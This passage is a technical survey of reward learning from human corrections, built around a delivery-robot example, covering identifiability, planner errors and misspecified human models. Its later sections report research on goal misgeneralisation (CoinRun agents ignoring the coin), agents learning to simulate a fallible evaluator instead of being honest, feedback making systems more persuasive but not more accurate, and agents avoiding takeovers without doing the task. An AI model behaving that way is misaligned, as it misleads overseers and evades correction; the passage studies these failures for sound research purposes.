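If the spread is zero, there is some direction v for which v · η is the same for every policy. Adding any multiple of v to the reward changes every policy's value by the same amount, so we cannot detect this change with any task reward.

This happens on the robot's original floor plan. The hall route spends no time on the rug or in the side room, and the rug route spends 0.1 on the rug and 0.09 in the side room. The invisible direction is +0.9 for the rug and −1 for the side room, because 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.09 × 1 = 0. An owner who scores the rug at −1 and the side room at 0 therefore behaves like one who scores them at −0.1 and −1. By varying a bonus on the rug route, the robot could learn that the owner scores this route at −0.1 in total, but not which of the two places the owner dislikes.

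If the robot can also cross the rug and stay in the side room, the three policies have a spread of about 0.067, so the guaranteed error is about 15ε, or 0.75 when ε = 0.05. This guarantee is weak for rewards between −1 and 1, because the robot spends at most a tenth of its discounted time on the rug. An error in the rug's reward changes a policy's value by at most a tenth as much, so it can fall within the tolerance and go undetected.

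#### A check that follows from the proof

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable sequence of tasks and tie-breaks exists. The agent can't tell in advance which of several tied policies the person would reject, but it can check its estimate with a method suggested by the theorem's proof. It sets the task reward to R = −c, proposes each of the K policies in turn, and sees whether the person objects. If the person accepts all K, the error is within the theorem's limit.

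With its estimates of −0.35 and 0.32, the robot would propose three policies under this task reward, and the owner would reject the two that cross the rug. If the owner had accepted all three, the estimate would have to be within about 0.06 of the true value for the side room and 0.56 for the rug. Acceptance here gives information about the whole reward, unlike silence on ordinary deliveries. But the owner has to judge routes as if the artificial task reward were real, for instance as if crossing the rug earned a bonus.

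### What full demonstrations would add

Full demonstrations don't remove the invisible direction. Even if the owner demonstrated the entire route for every possible task reward on the original floor plan, the two explanations would still fit equally well, because the ambiguity comes from the building.

Full demonstrations can be more precise than demonstrations given only where the agent fails. A person who demonstrates in every task keeps providing information after the agent's losses fall below ε, so the halving procedure can continue to any accuracy. Full demonstrations may also cover choices the agent happened to get right. This advantage matters most if the tasks vary.

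Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, establish how much even ideal demonstrations can reveal. They assume that the learner knows each expert's complete policy, with the exact probability of every action in every state. The experts value some randomness in their actions, to a degree λ. With one expert in one environment, a reward fits the policy if and only if it has the form

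r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

for some function v of the state. Any v will do, so one number per state remains free. This is the potential shaping described earlier, and no further data from the same expert would remove it. If the reward depends only on the state, one expert can be enough, but only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The robot's building has five states, and the relevant matrix would need a rank of 4. Its rank is 1, because the robot has a real choice only at the dock.

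#### Several experts or several environments

A second expert with the same reward but different transition probabilities or a different discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. Each expert leaves one unknown function v over the |S| states, so two experts leave 2|S| unknown numbers. The formula must give the same reward for both experts at every state and action, which provides |S| equations for each action. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. Anyone who knows the two environments can check this before collecting demonstrations.

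In a 100-cell grid world, observing two experts with different levels of random movement, or with different discount factors, was enough to identify the reward. The two experts could also be one person acting in two buildings. When a person corrects an agent after a failure, however, the learner sees only the choices the person makes after taking over, so these corrections may not identify the reward even when the rank condition is met.

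If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. A person may prefer sunny days, but that preference can't affect their route. In a fixed environment, every policy spends the same amount of time in the rain, so this preference is another part of the reward that demonstrations can't reveal.

An agent doesn't always need the missing part of the reward to act well. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition under which every reward that fits the known experts produces optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. They tested it in a grid world with wind, which the agent can't influence. Four experts with different wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, but a reward learned from them was good enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern. Restricting the form of the reward can also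 help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the full reward was unidentifiable, but it became exactly identifiable once the learner knew it was a weighted sum of three given features.

These results assume that the experts fit the model of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes this assumption for several demonstrators whose degree of suboptimality is known. If their combined behaviour is near optimal, or covers enough of the alternatives, the feasible set is close to the one an optimal demonstrator would leave. The coverage condition is more useful for corrections, because people often perform them badly but from many different states.

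### Acting while the reward is still ambiguous

When the feasible set contains rewards with different optimal behaviour, most methods pick one and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose choosing the action whose worst loss over the whole feasible set is smallest. That worst loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use. If this loss is too large, the agent needs more data before anyone relies on it.

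The framework accepts any evidence that restricts the reward to a set, including the knowledge that a demonstrator is within t of optimal. This gives the same inequality as silence with a tolerance of t. In one example, the goal is to estimate how strongly a simulated person prefers one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the value to between −0.62 and 1.02, and the true value was 0.39. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An answer based on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

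The delivery robot could use the same approach for its invisible direction. Suppose it learns on the original plan that the rug and the side room carry a combined penalty of 0.1 for the owner, and then has to work on the rearranged plan. The table gives its regret in the two extreme cases.

| Robot's choice | Owner dislikes only the rug | Owner mainly dislikes the side room |
|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 0.082 | 0 |
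| Through the hall and side room | 0 | 0.098 |
| Hall on 46 per cent of deliveries, rug on the rest | 0.045 | 0.045 |

If the robot must commit to one route, the robust choice is to cross the rug, which is wrong for this owner. Choosing between the routes at random roughly halves the worst loss. But with ε = 0.05, an owner who judges the policy as a whole would then never count a failure, so the robot would keep crossing the rug on about half its deliveries. If it had committed to the rug, it would have lost more at first, but the owner's correction would have ruled out the wrong explanation.

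## Failures that are not caused by a wrong reward

The limit on mistakes assumes that every failure means the agent's reward estimate is wrong. But an agent with a good reward estimate can fail because, for instance, its planner stops searching too early or its map is out of date. The person sees the same bad behaviour as when the estimate is wrong, and gives the same correction. If the learner responds by changing its estimate, it may rule out the true reward.

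### How much error a cut can absorb

Amin and colleagues prove that a cut keeps the true reward if the agent plans perfectly for its estimate and the person corrects optimally. Their argument extends to imperfect planning and imperfect corrections. Let δp be the most value the agent's policy can lose compared with the best policy for its estimate c + R, measured under that estimate. Let δh be the most value the correction can lose under the true reward w + R.

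The agent lost more than ε and the correction lost at most δh, so the correction beats the attempt by more than the difference:

(w + R) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) > ε − δh

By the agent's own estimate, no policy beats its attempt by more than δp:

(c + R) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) ≤ δp

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(w − c) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) > ε − δp − δh

The cut keeps the true reward w if the left side is at least zero, which is certain only if the two errors add up to no more than the tolerance (δp + δh ≤ ε). Otherwise, whether the cut keeps w depends on the task.

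Errors that total less than the tolerance do little damage. The limit on mistakes stays the same except that ε − δp − δh replaces ε inside the logarithm. With ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, the limit rises from 1,065 to 1,217 if the errors total 0.05, and to 1,571 if they total 0.09. This is a reason to set the tolerance above the combined error expected from the planner and the person. Alternatively, the learner can move the cut and keep every candidate u for which (u − c) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) is at least ε − δp − δh. When the errors exceed the tolerance, this cut removes less than half of the ellipsoid, but it always keeps the true reward.

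#### A planning slip that removes the true reward

After its first mistake in the earlier example, the delivery robot estimates −0.35 for the rug and 0.32 for the side room. The true values are −1 and 0. Suppose it makes another delivery on the rearranged plan, where the right route goes through the hall and the side room. This route is also best under the robot's estimate, but its planner runs out of time and leaves it standing in the hall. The robot loses 0.162, which is above the tolerance of 0.05, so the owner demonstrates the right route.

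The correction spends 0.09 more discounted time in the side room than the stalled robot did, and neither run touches the rug. The cut therefore keeps only side-room rewards of at least 0.32, which rules out the true value of 0. The robot stalled because its planner ran out of time, but the algorithm treats the failure as evidence that the owner likes the side room.

The true reward is still inside the ellipsoid after this first error, but only by luck, because the new ellipsoid extends beyond the half it has to contain. If the planner stalls again on the next delivery, the ellipsoid excludes every side-room reward below about 0.47, including the true value, and no later cut can bring that value back.

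The robot could have caught this before updating its reward estimate, because the correction scored 0.19 higher than standing in the hall under that estimate. If an agent plans optimally, no correction can score higher than its own attempt under the reward estimate it planned with. If one does, the difference is a lower limit on the agent's planning error, provided that its model of the environment is right.

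### Replanning with the inferred reward

A useful first test is to fit a reward to the correction and have the agent replan with it in the same situation. If the failure persists, the old reward wasn't the only cause. For example, a robot whose planner runs out of time would still stall in the hall, no matter how high the new reward for the side room.

The replanning test is less informative when the failure disappears, because a wrong reward can compensate for another fault. Suppose the robot in the original floor plan knows that the rug is worth −5 and the desk 1, but its map wrongly shows a hall twelve cells long instead of one. The hall route then appears to be worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, which is less than the rug route's 0.31, so the robot crosses the rug. The owner demonstrates the hall route. A learner that trusts the map infers that the rug's reward is at most −5.28, which rules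 out the true value. With the new reward the robot takes the hall, so the update looks like a success.

The reverse test is to keep the old reward, repair the suspected part, and plan again. If the failure disappears, the human's correction gave no reason to change the reward. If the suspected fault is in planning, the repair can be a longer search or an exact solver run on a small version of the task.

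### Telling the other causes apart

#### Wrong dynamics or perception

If an agent's model of its environment is wrong, the recordings can reveal its wrong predictions. In the last example, the map predicted twelve steps in the hall, but the owner's run took one. It is therefore worth comparing predicted and recorded next states, in both the failed attempt and the correction, before refitting the reward. To test whether the model or the reward caused the failure, one can correct the transition probabilities from the recordings and replan with the old reward.

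If the agent misperceives its surroundings, the failure tends to vary with conditions that affect its sensors. For example, the robot may cross the rug only in the evening, when its camera can't distinguish the rug from the floor. Someone can test this by entering the true state by hand. If the robot then avoids the rug with its old reward, that reward already penalized crossing the rug, and the robot crossed it because it failed to detect it.

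#### An earlier choice that does damage later

Suppose the robot grips a parcel by its edge at the dock, and the parcel slips two subtasks later as the robot turns. The supervisor sees the later subtask fail and, following HI-IRL, demonstrates that subtask from its first state. The parcel is already hanging loose by then, so the demonstration doesn't include the choice of grip. A method that pushes the agent away from failed attempts may also penalise the place where the parcel fell.

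When the fault lies in an earlier subtask, the person typically also does badly from the same starting state. To check, the agent can attempt the subtask from a state that a good full run reached, and the person can attempt it from the state the agent reached. If the agent succeeds and the person fails, the fault lies earlier. The supervisor can then go back one subtask at a time until the person can finish the task, and record the correction there. The reward may still be wrong, perhaps because it undervalues a secure grip, but the choice at the dock is the informative one.

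#### A feature missing from the reward model

Sometimes no weights can match what the person wants. In the earlier carpet example, the robot could cross two carpet tiles in 4 steps or take 8 steps over clear floor, and the tolerance was 1. Suppose the owner corrects the carpet route on a rainy day but lets it pass on a dry one. The correction implies that the carpet penalty c is above 2.5, but the lack of one on the dry day implies that c is at most 2.5. No value of c fits both because the owner minds wet wheels and the reward model has no feature for the weather.

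With any penalty, the robot will be wrong on one kind of day, so failures continue after every refit. A method that only penalises violated constraints may settle near 2.5 without revealing the contradiction, so listing the responses that fit the learned reward poorly helps.

An inattentive owner would also respond inconsistently. One can separate the two explanations by presenting the same choice several times and varying only the suspected feature. If the feature matters, the responses will change with it. An inattentive owner would also give contradictory responses among the dry days. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of two traditions of inferring preferences from behaviour, treats some omission of this kind as inevitable.

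#### A subtask end whose value is unknown

A person who corrects one subtask usually has the rest of the task in mind. Suppose the reward is −1 per step and a delivery robot's current subtask ends when it reaches any point in a lift lobby. The robot takes 4 steps and stops on the left. Its owner takes 6 steps and stops on the right, beside the lift. The rest of the delivery takes 8 steps from the left and 3 from the right, so the owner's route takes 9 steps in total and the robot's takes 12.

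If the learner scores only the subtask, the correction looks two steps worse than the failed attempt. The learner may conclude that the owner is irrational, or invent a reward for something along the owner's path. In this kind of failure, the two runs end in different states, and the correction looks poor only when the scoring stops at the subgoal. One test is to finish the task from both end states and compare the total scores. Another is to have the owner correct the robot again, but finish where the robot did. If the owner no longer takes the detour, its purpose was to reach the original end position.

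The problem mostly disappears if the subgoal specifies the complete state, including orientation, load and battery charge, because the rest of the task is then the same for both runs, apart from the effect of arriving earlier or later. Otherwise, the learner can treat the value of each end state as another unknown, which takes more data, or let corrections continue past the subgoal, as Amin and colleagues do.

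#### A poor correction

The correction itself may be bad, as in the takeover data of Teegavarapu and colleagues. One sign is that it scores worse than the agent's attempt under every reward consistent with the other evidence, even when the scoring covers the whole task. Another is that the person corrects the same failure differently a second time.

The person can watch recordings of both runs and say which they prefer, then repeat the correction from the same state without time pressure. The spread in value between repetitions roughly estimates δh, though it may miss an error common to all of them. For example, if the repetitions differ by 0.08 and ε is 0.05, the ordinary cut is not safe even with a perfect planner. The learner should move the cut back by at least 0.03 or wait for a larger failure.

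### When the model of the person is wrong

Repeating a demonstration won't expose a mistake that the person makes every time. The learner can interpret such a mistake correctly only if its model of the person includes it, and no model will include every such mistake. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers had tried to improve these models by adding known biases by hand or learning the biases from data. But it was unclear how accurate a model had to be.

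#### An optimistic answer from 2022

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reported one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measured error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one. This divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

Hong and colleagues' discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any data set and any positive limit on the divergence, some demonstrator stays within the limit in every state but leads the learner to a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, for some rewards, the demonstrator is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny window around the one action in the data. They think this is unlikely in practice, because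 the deviation has to fall exactly on the observed actions.

The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. The likelihood then has a single peak, whose sharpness is at least some constant k, and the inferred parameters θ̃ satisfy

E‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ≤ (2/k) · E[KL divergence]

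where θ∗ are the true parameters and the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. The proof also assumes that the data identify the reward when the model is correct.

Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence for two common biases. If a person misjudges the transition probabilities, the divergence is at most 2|A|Rmax/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in those probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 400, so the bound is loose even for small errors. The bound for a person who discounts the future too heavily has a similar form.

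Their experiments were more reassuring than the bounds. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were too short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as they diverged from the assumed model. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-optimal player towards a policy fitted to these demonstrations.

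In all of these tests, the reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A learner with many unknowns has more ways to mistake a person's bias for a preference.

#### A more pessimistic answer from 2024

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can have almost the same parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Their own measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically.

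By this measure, if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the reward it infers and the true reward. The same is true if its transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Both results cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, and the discount factor result excludes only environments where actions make no difference. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, a small change in the observed policy can also correspond to a large change in the reward, which matters because a learner usually has to estimate the policy from a few recordings.

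Potential shaping explains the result about discounting. Adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not change the choices of someone who discounts at γ. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs from γ by 0.01, an amount 0.01 · Φ(s′) does not cancel and acts like a real reward for reaching s′. This false reward is 1 when Φ(s′) is 100, and it can be arbitrarily large because the general problem does not limit the size of Φ.

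A learner that considers only a few features may avoid this. Suppose that in the robot's building only the rug's reward is unknown, its true value is −5, and the owner is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. If the owner discounts at 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9, the learner estimates −5.6, which is a noticeable but not disastrous error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. A practical check is to refit the reward under several plausible discount factors and transition models and see whether the agent's behaviour changes on the tasks that matter.

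Villin and colleagues give a more favourable guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their regret bounds for new environments still hold when the expert departs from the assumed model, with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This error doesn't depend on how well the learner chooses its queries, so active selection can't compensate for an expert who is consistently wrong.

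Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a person's biases and their reward from a single data set. The tests above therefore change one thing at a time, such as the starting state, the map or the time available to the person.

### Learning when nobody demonstrates optimally

A learner can use a limit on how much reward a person loses through errors, instead of modelling how the person errs. This limit narrows the feasible set of reward functions in the same way as the absence of a demonstration does.

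*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines data from one optimal expert with limits on how much value weaker experts lose. It shows that a weaker expert narrows the feasible set of rewards only by taking actions that the optimal expert avoids, and narrows it most when the value lost is small. For example, if a weaker driver takes a different line through a corner and loses at most a tenth of a second, that line can't be much worse than the best driver's. A limit so loose that any behaviour would satisfy it adds no information.

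*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not need the optimal expert. The learner receives a declared limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, and keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. The guarantees hold only if no limit is so low that it excludes the true reward. If a guarantee relies on the demonstrators' combined behaviour being near optimal, the limits must also be small. If it relies on coverage instead, some demonstrator's limit must rule out each seriously wrong reward, and that limit must be close to the amount the demonstrator actually lost.

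The paper also shows that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the feasible set if the declared limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on state–action pairs that nobody has visited before, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If a new demonstrator spends 20 per cent of the time on new pairs and earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs, the limit must be below 0.004. This is less strict than it sounds, because the paper scales rewards to sum to one over all pairs.

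The main experiment used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The baseline was a maximum entropy method fitted to all the recordings together. The table shows how much value the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

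| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is closer to targeted demonstrations, where each recording may be good in one place and poor elsewhere. Maximum entropy hardly improved in this version because most of the recordings at any given portal showed someone who didn't know how to use it.

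However, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, because every policy is optimal for it. A low score therefore shows that the learned reward is compatible with optimal behaviour, but not that it matches the true reward. The method avoids constant rewards by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately weak policy.

A second test used a language model and arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. The learned score was higher for the correct answer than for one with a small error 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

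Someone collecting corrections rarely knows what limits to declare. The paper suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. Setting a limit too tight, like underestimating δh, can exclude the true reward. Repeated corrections from the same state provide a starting point for setting the limit.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate the quality of each demonstrator from the recordings. They assume that demonstrator i chooses actions with precision βᵢ under a reward θ + bᵢ, where θ is the shared true reward and bᵢ is a personal bias. Ordinary IRL fits all the recordings as if they came from one expert, so its policy achieves only the demonstrators' average return. Across 121 combinations of bias and precision in a grid world, each with five simulated demonstrators,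 the new method performed 30.3 per cent better on average. The gain was largest when demonstrators acted precisely on biased rewards.

Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that their method recovers the true reward. Adding any amount to the reward parameters θ and subtracting it from every demonstrator's bias bᵢ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the method can't detect a bias that all the demonstrators share. If one person supplies all the corrections, the recordings alone are not enough to separate any of that person's bias from the reward.

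## Wrong rewards that never cause a failure

An agent can also have a wrong reward and never fail. The person then has no reason to demonstrate anything, so the error stays in the reward until the tasks change. For example, the delivery robot that valued the rug at zero never failed on its training plan, because it took the hall, which was the shorter route.

There are four ways a reward can be wrong without causing a failure. It may lead to the same behaviour as the right reward in every task so far. It may lead to worse behaviour, but the loss may be too small to exceed the tolerance. The loss may be large but occur where the person can't see it. Or the agent may learn to avoid situations where the person takes over, without learning to do the task.

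### When both rewards recommend the same behaviour

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether trained agents can cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent earns reward only by collecting the coin.

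In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new environment an agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward in training.

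It is hard to say exactly which goal the agents had learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which suggests a goal of moving right. But the agent's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Inferring the goal from behaviour would therefore have given a different answer from inferring it from the value estimates, and neither answer would have included the coin.

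These agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from a correct reward, not from demonstrations, but demonstrations on the training levels would have been just as ambiguous. A supervisor could have corrected every fall and collision without showing whether the aim was to collect the coin or to move right. Langosco and colleagues liken this ambiguity to what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability in IRL, which a different environment could resolve. An IRL algorithm can keep both rewards in its feasible set, whereas the trained network learned one behaviour, with no sign that there was an alternative.

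Even after the coin is moved, a wrong goal can look like a lack of skill. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. A supervisor who only counted coins might conclude that the agent had the right goal and needed more practice.

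#### How much variation it takes

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

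It is also hard to predict which of several coinciding features an agent will follow. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line were offered a yellow gem and a red line. They usually chose the gem (89 per cent of 102 trials), so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some with one goal and some with two in sequence, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. Shape, by contrast, generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did.

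Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. HI-IRL begins each refit from the previous reward network, so if reward networks behave similarly, a misreading of the first demonstrations could persist despite later corrections. Comparing HI-IRL's final reward with one fitted from scratch on all the recordings would test this.

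Once the competing rewards are explicit, very little feedback may be enough to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information, and their algorithm produced two candidate rewards. A person then only chose between two pictures, each showing a situation with a high reward under one candidate. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without human feedback got it in 65.42 per cent. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covered one game in which one of the candidates happened to be right.

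### When the loss stays below the tolerance

A wrong reward can also cause bad behaviour that is too rare to count. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that may learn a proxy goal instead of the true one. It calls a task *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy does badly on the true goal.

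Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training tasks are distinguishing. A policy that optimizes the proxy loses nothing on the other tasks and at most 1 on each distinguishing task, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training that only gets within ε of the best average return can therefore produce this policy. If a share β of the tasks after deployment are distinguishing, and the policy can lose more than C on each, its average loss can exceed βC. For example, with α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 on average in training can lose more than 0.5 on average after deployment.

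Here ε describes imperfect training, but the same arithmetic applies to a person who judges the agent by its average performance. A person who judged each task separately would notice the rare ones on which the agent does badly, provided they were watching at the time.

In the paper's experiments, a mouse had to find cheese or open chests in small mazes. With randomly sampled levels, about 10 per cent had to be distinguishing to prevent goal misgeneralisation in two of the environments, and about 1 per cent in the third. Training more often on levels where the agent's regret seemed highest usually reduced the share needed. The most flexible version, which knew the best achievable return exactly, was robust at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return, it did worse than random sampling in the environment with chests. In reward learning,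 the agent also cannot calculate its true regret without already knowing the person's reward.

#### Small losses that grow

A wrong reward can also cause only a small loss in every task because the building's layout limits how much the robot can lose by acting on it. In the rearranged plan, the rug leads straight to the desk. Suppose the owner scores the desk at 1 and the rug at only −1.3. The rug route is then worth 0.77 and the hall route 0.81. A robot that scores the rug at zero takes the rug route and loses 0.04, which an owner with ε = 0.05 accepts every time.

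Now suppose there are no parcels, so the desk is worth nothing, and the robot earns a task reward of 0.1 per step for charging on the rug. It goes there and stays, which has a true value of −1.2, whereas waiting in the hall would have been worth 0. The loss is thirty times the one the owner accepted. The error had little effect before because the robot spent only a tenth of its discounted time on the rug, which is also why the spread of its policies was so small.

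### When the person cannot see the fault

Suppose the delivery robot scrapes a cabinet in the side room, where the owner's camera doesn't reach. The owner would object but doesn't see it. A learner that treats the owner's silence as evidence will conclude that scraping the cabinet is acceptable.

A permanent blind spot differs from an occasional lapse of attention because more data make the error worse. If the learner assumes that the owner notices nine scrapes in ten, each delivery with an unreported scrape multiplies by ten the odds that the owner doesn't mind scrapes. After three deliveries, the odds have risen a thousandfold, although the owner saw none of the scrapes. Counting each delivery as only one observation doesn't help, since the camera misses the side room every time. The learner needs information about what the owner could see, and should give no weight to silence about anything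 else.

The person may also see the fault but find it too difficult to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems more persuasive to the people judging their answers, but no more accurate. In such cases, the person may make fewer corrections because the agent has become harder to judge.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on feedback from a fallible evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. Telling the truth and saying what the evaluator would believe earn different feedback only when the evaluator is wrong, and the feedback then favours simulating the evaluator.

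### When the agent learns to avoid takeovers

Some methods use takeovers as the reward itself. RLIF, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the agent a reward of −1 when the person takes over and 0 otherwise. The agent's whole objective is then to avoid takeovers, and it may find ways to do so that have little to do with the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains when this objective is good enough.

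#### The geometry

Let the occupancy vector η have an entry for each pair of state and action, and let φ(s, a) be the probability that the person intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's discounted rate of takeovers is

I(η) = Σ φ(s, a) η(s, a), with the sum over all states and actions

If the agent can choose its actions at random, the possible occupancy vectors form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many dimensions. The rate I is linear in η, so the vectors that minimise it form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. Policies whose vectors lie on this face all have the same takeover rate, so takeovers alone give no reason to prefer one of them.

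What matters is how much these policies differ under the person's true reward r. Pronovost and colleagues measure this by the largest value of

r · (η − η′)

for any two occupancy vectors η and η′ on the face. If this range is at most ε, any policy on the face is within ε of the best one there. If it is large, the takeovers are uninformative, and an agent can avoid all of them while doing the task badly.

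If a person intervenes whenever the agent departs from a single optimal policy, only that policy remains on the face, whereas preventing just one bad action leaves almost all other policies there. The table shows the measure for the delivery robot's original plan, with a rug reward of −5. The robot can take the hall route (worth 0.9), take the rug route (worth 0.31), or wait in the hall forever (worth 0).

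| When the owner takes over | Policies with the fewest takeovers | Range of true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | All three | 0.9 |
| On the rug | Hall route, waiting | 0.9 |
| When the robot waits in the hall | Hall route, rug route | 0.59 |
| In both cases | Hall route | 0 |

Taking over on the rug lets the owner stop the robot from crossing it, but doesn't give the robot any reason to deliver the parcel. The range stays at 0.9 because the robot can still wait, which is the worst option.

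#### Choosing among the remaining policies

RLIF also gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. Pronovost and colleagues show that, as the bonus approaches zero, RLIF selects the policy that would be best on the face if the task reward were zero everywhere. RLIF therefore doesn't favor policies that finish the task.

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, which typically comes from imitating demonstrations. It penalises both takeovers and departures from that policy, maximising

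E Σ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

The sum is over time steps, KL is the divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the prior's, and ω sets the strength of the second penalty. As ω approaches zero, RIFT behaves as if the reward on the face were ln π₀(a | s), again with a bonus for randomness. The takeovers rule out some behaviour, and the prior policy supplies the information about the task that the takeovers don't provide.

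The result depends on the prior policy being good. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when the face contains more than one occupancy vector, any one a method selects is suboptimal under some reward. RIFT also can't repair a wrong goal that never prompts a takeover. If the prior policy causes no takeovers, leaving it unchanged incurs neither penalty and scores zero, the highest possible score. For example, an agent that had learned to run past the coin would keep doing so if nobody stopped it.

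#### The lunar lander

The experiments used emergency stops, which end the run without showing the agent what to do instead. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, one simulated supervisor stopped the agent if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid the stops, but RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, whereas RIFT learned to land. When the stops depended on horizontal position instead, most of RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which that rule did nothing to prevent.

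The researchers then extended the descent rule so that it would have stopped even the expert's landings. RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Its policy was therefore not limited to behaviour it had seen.

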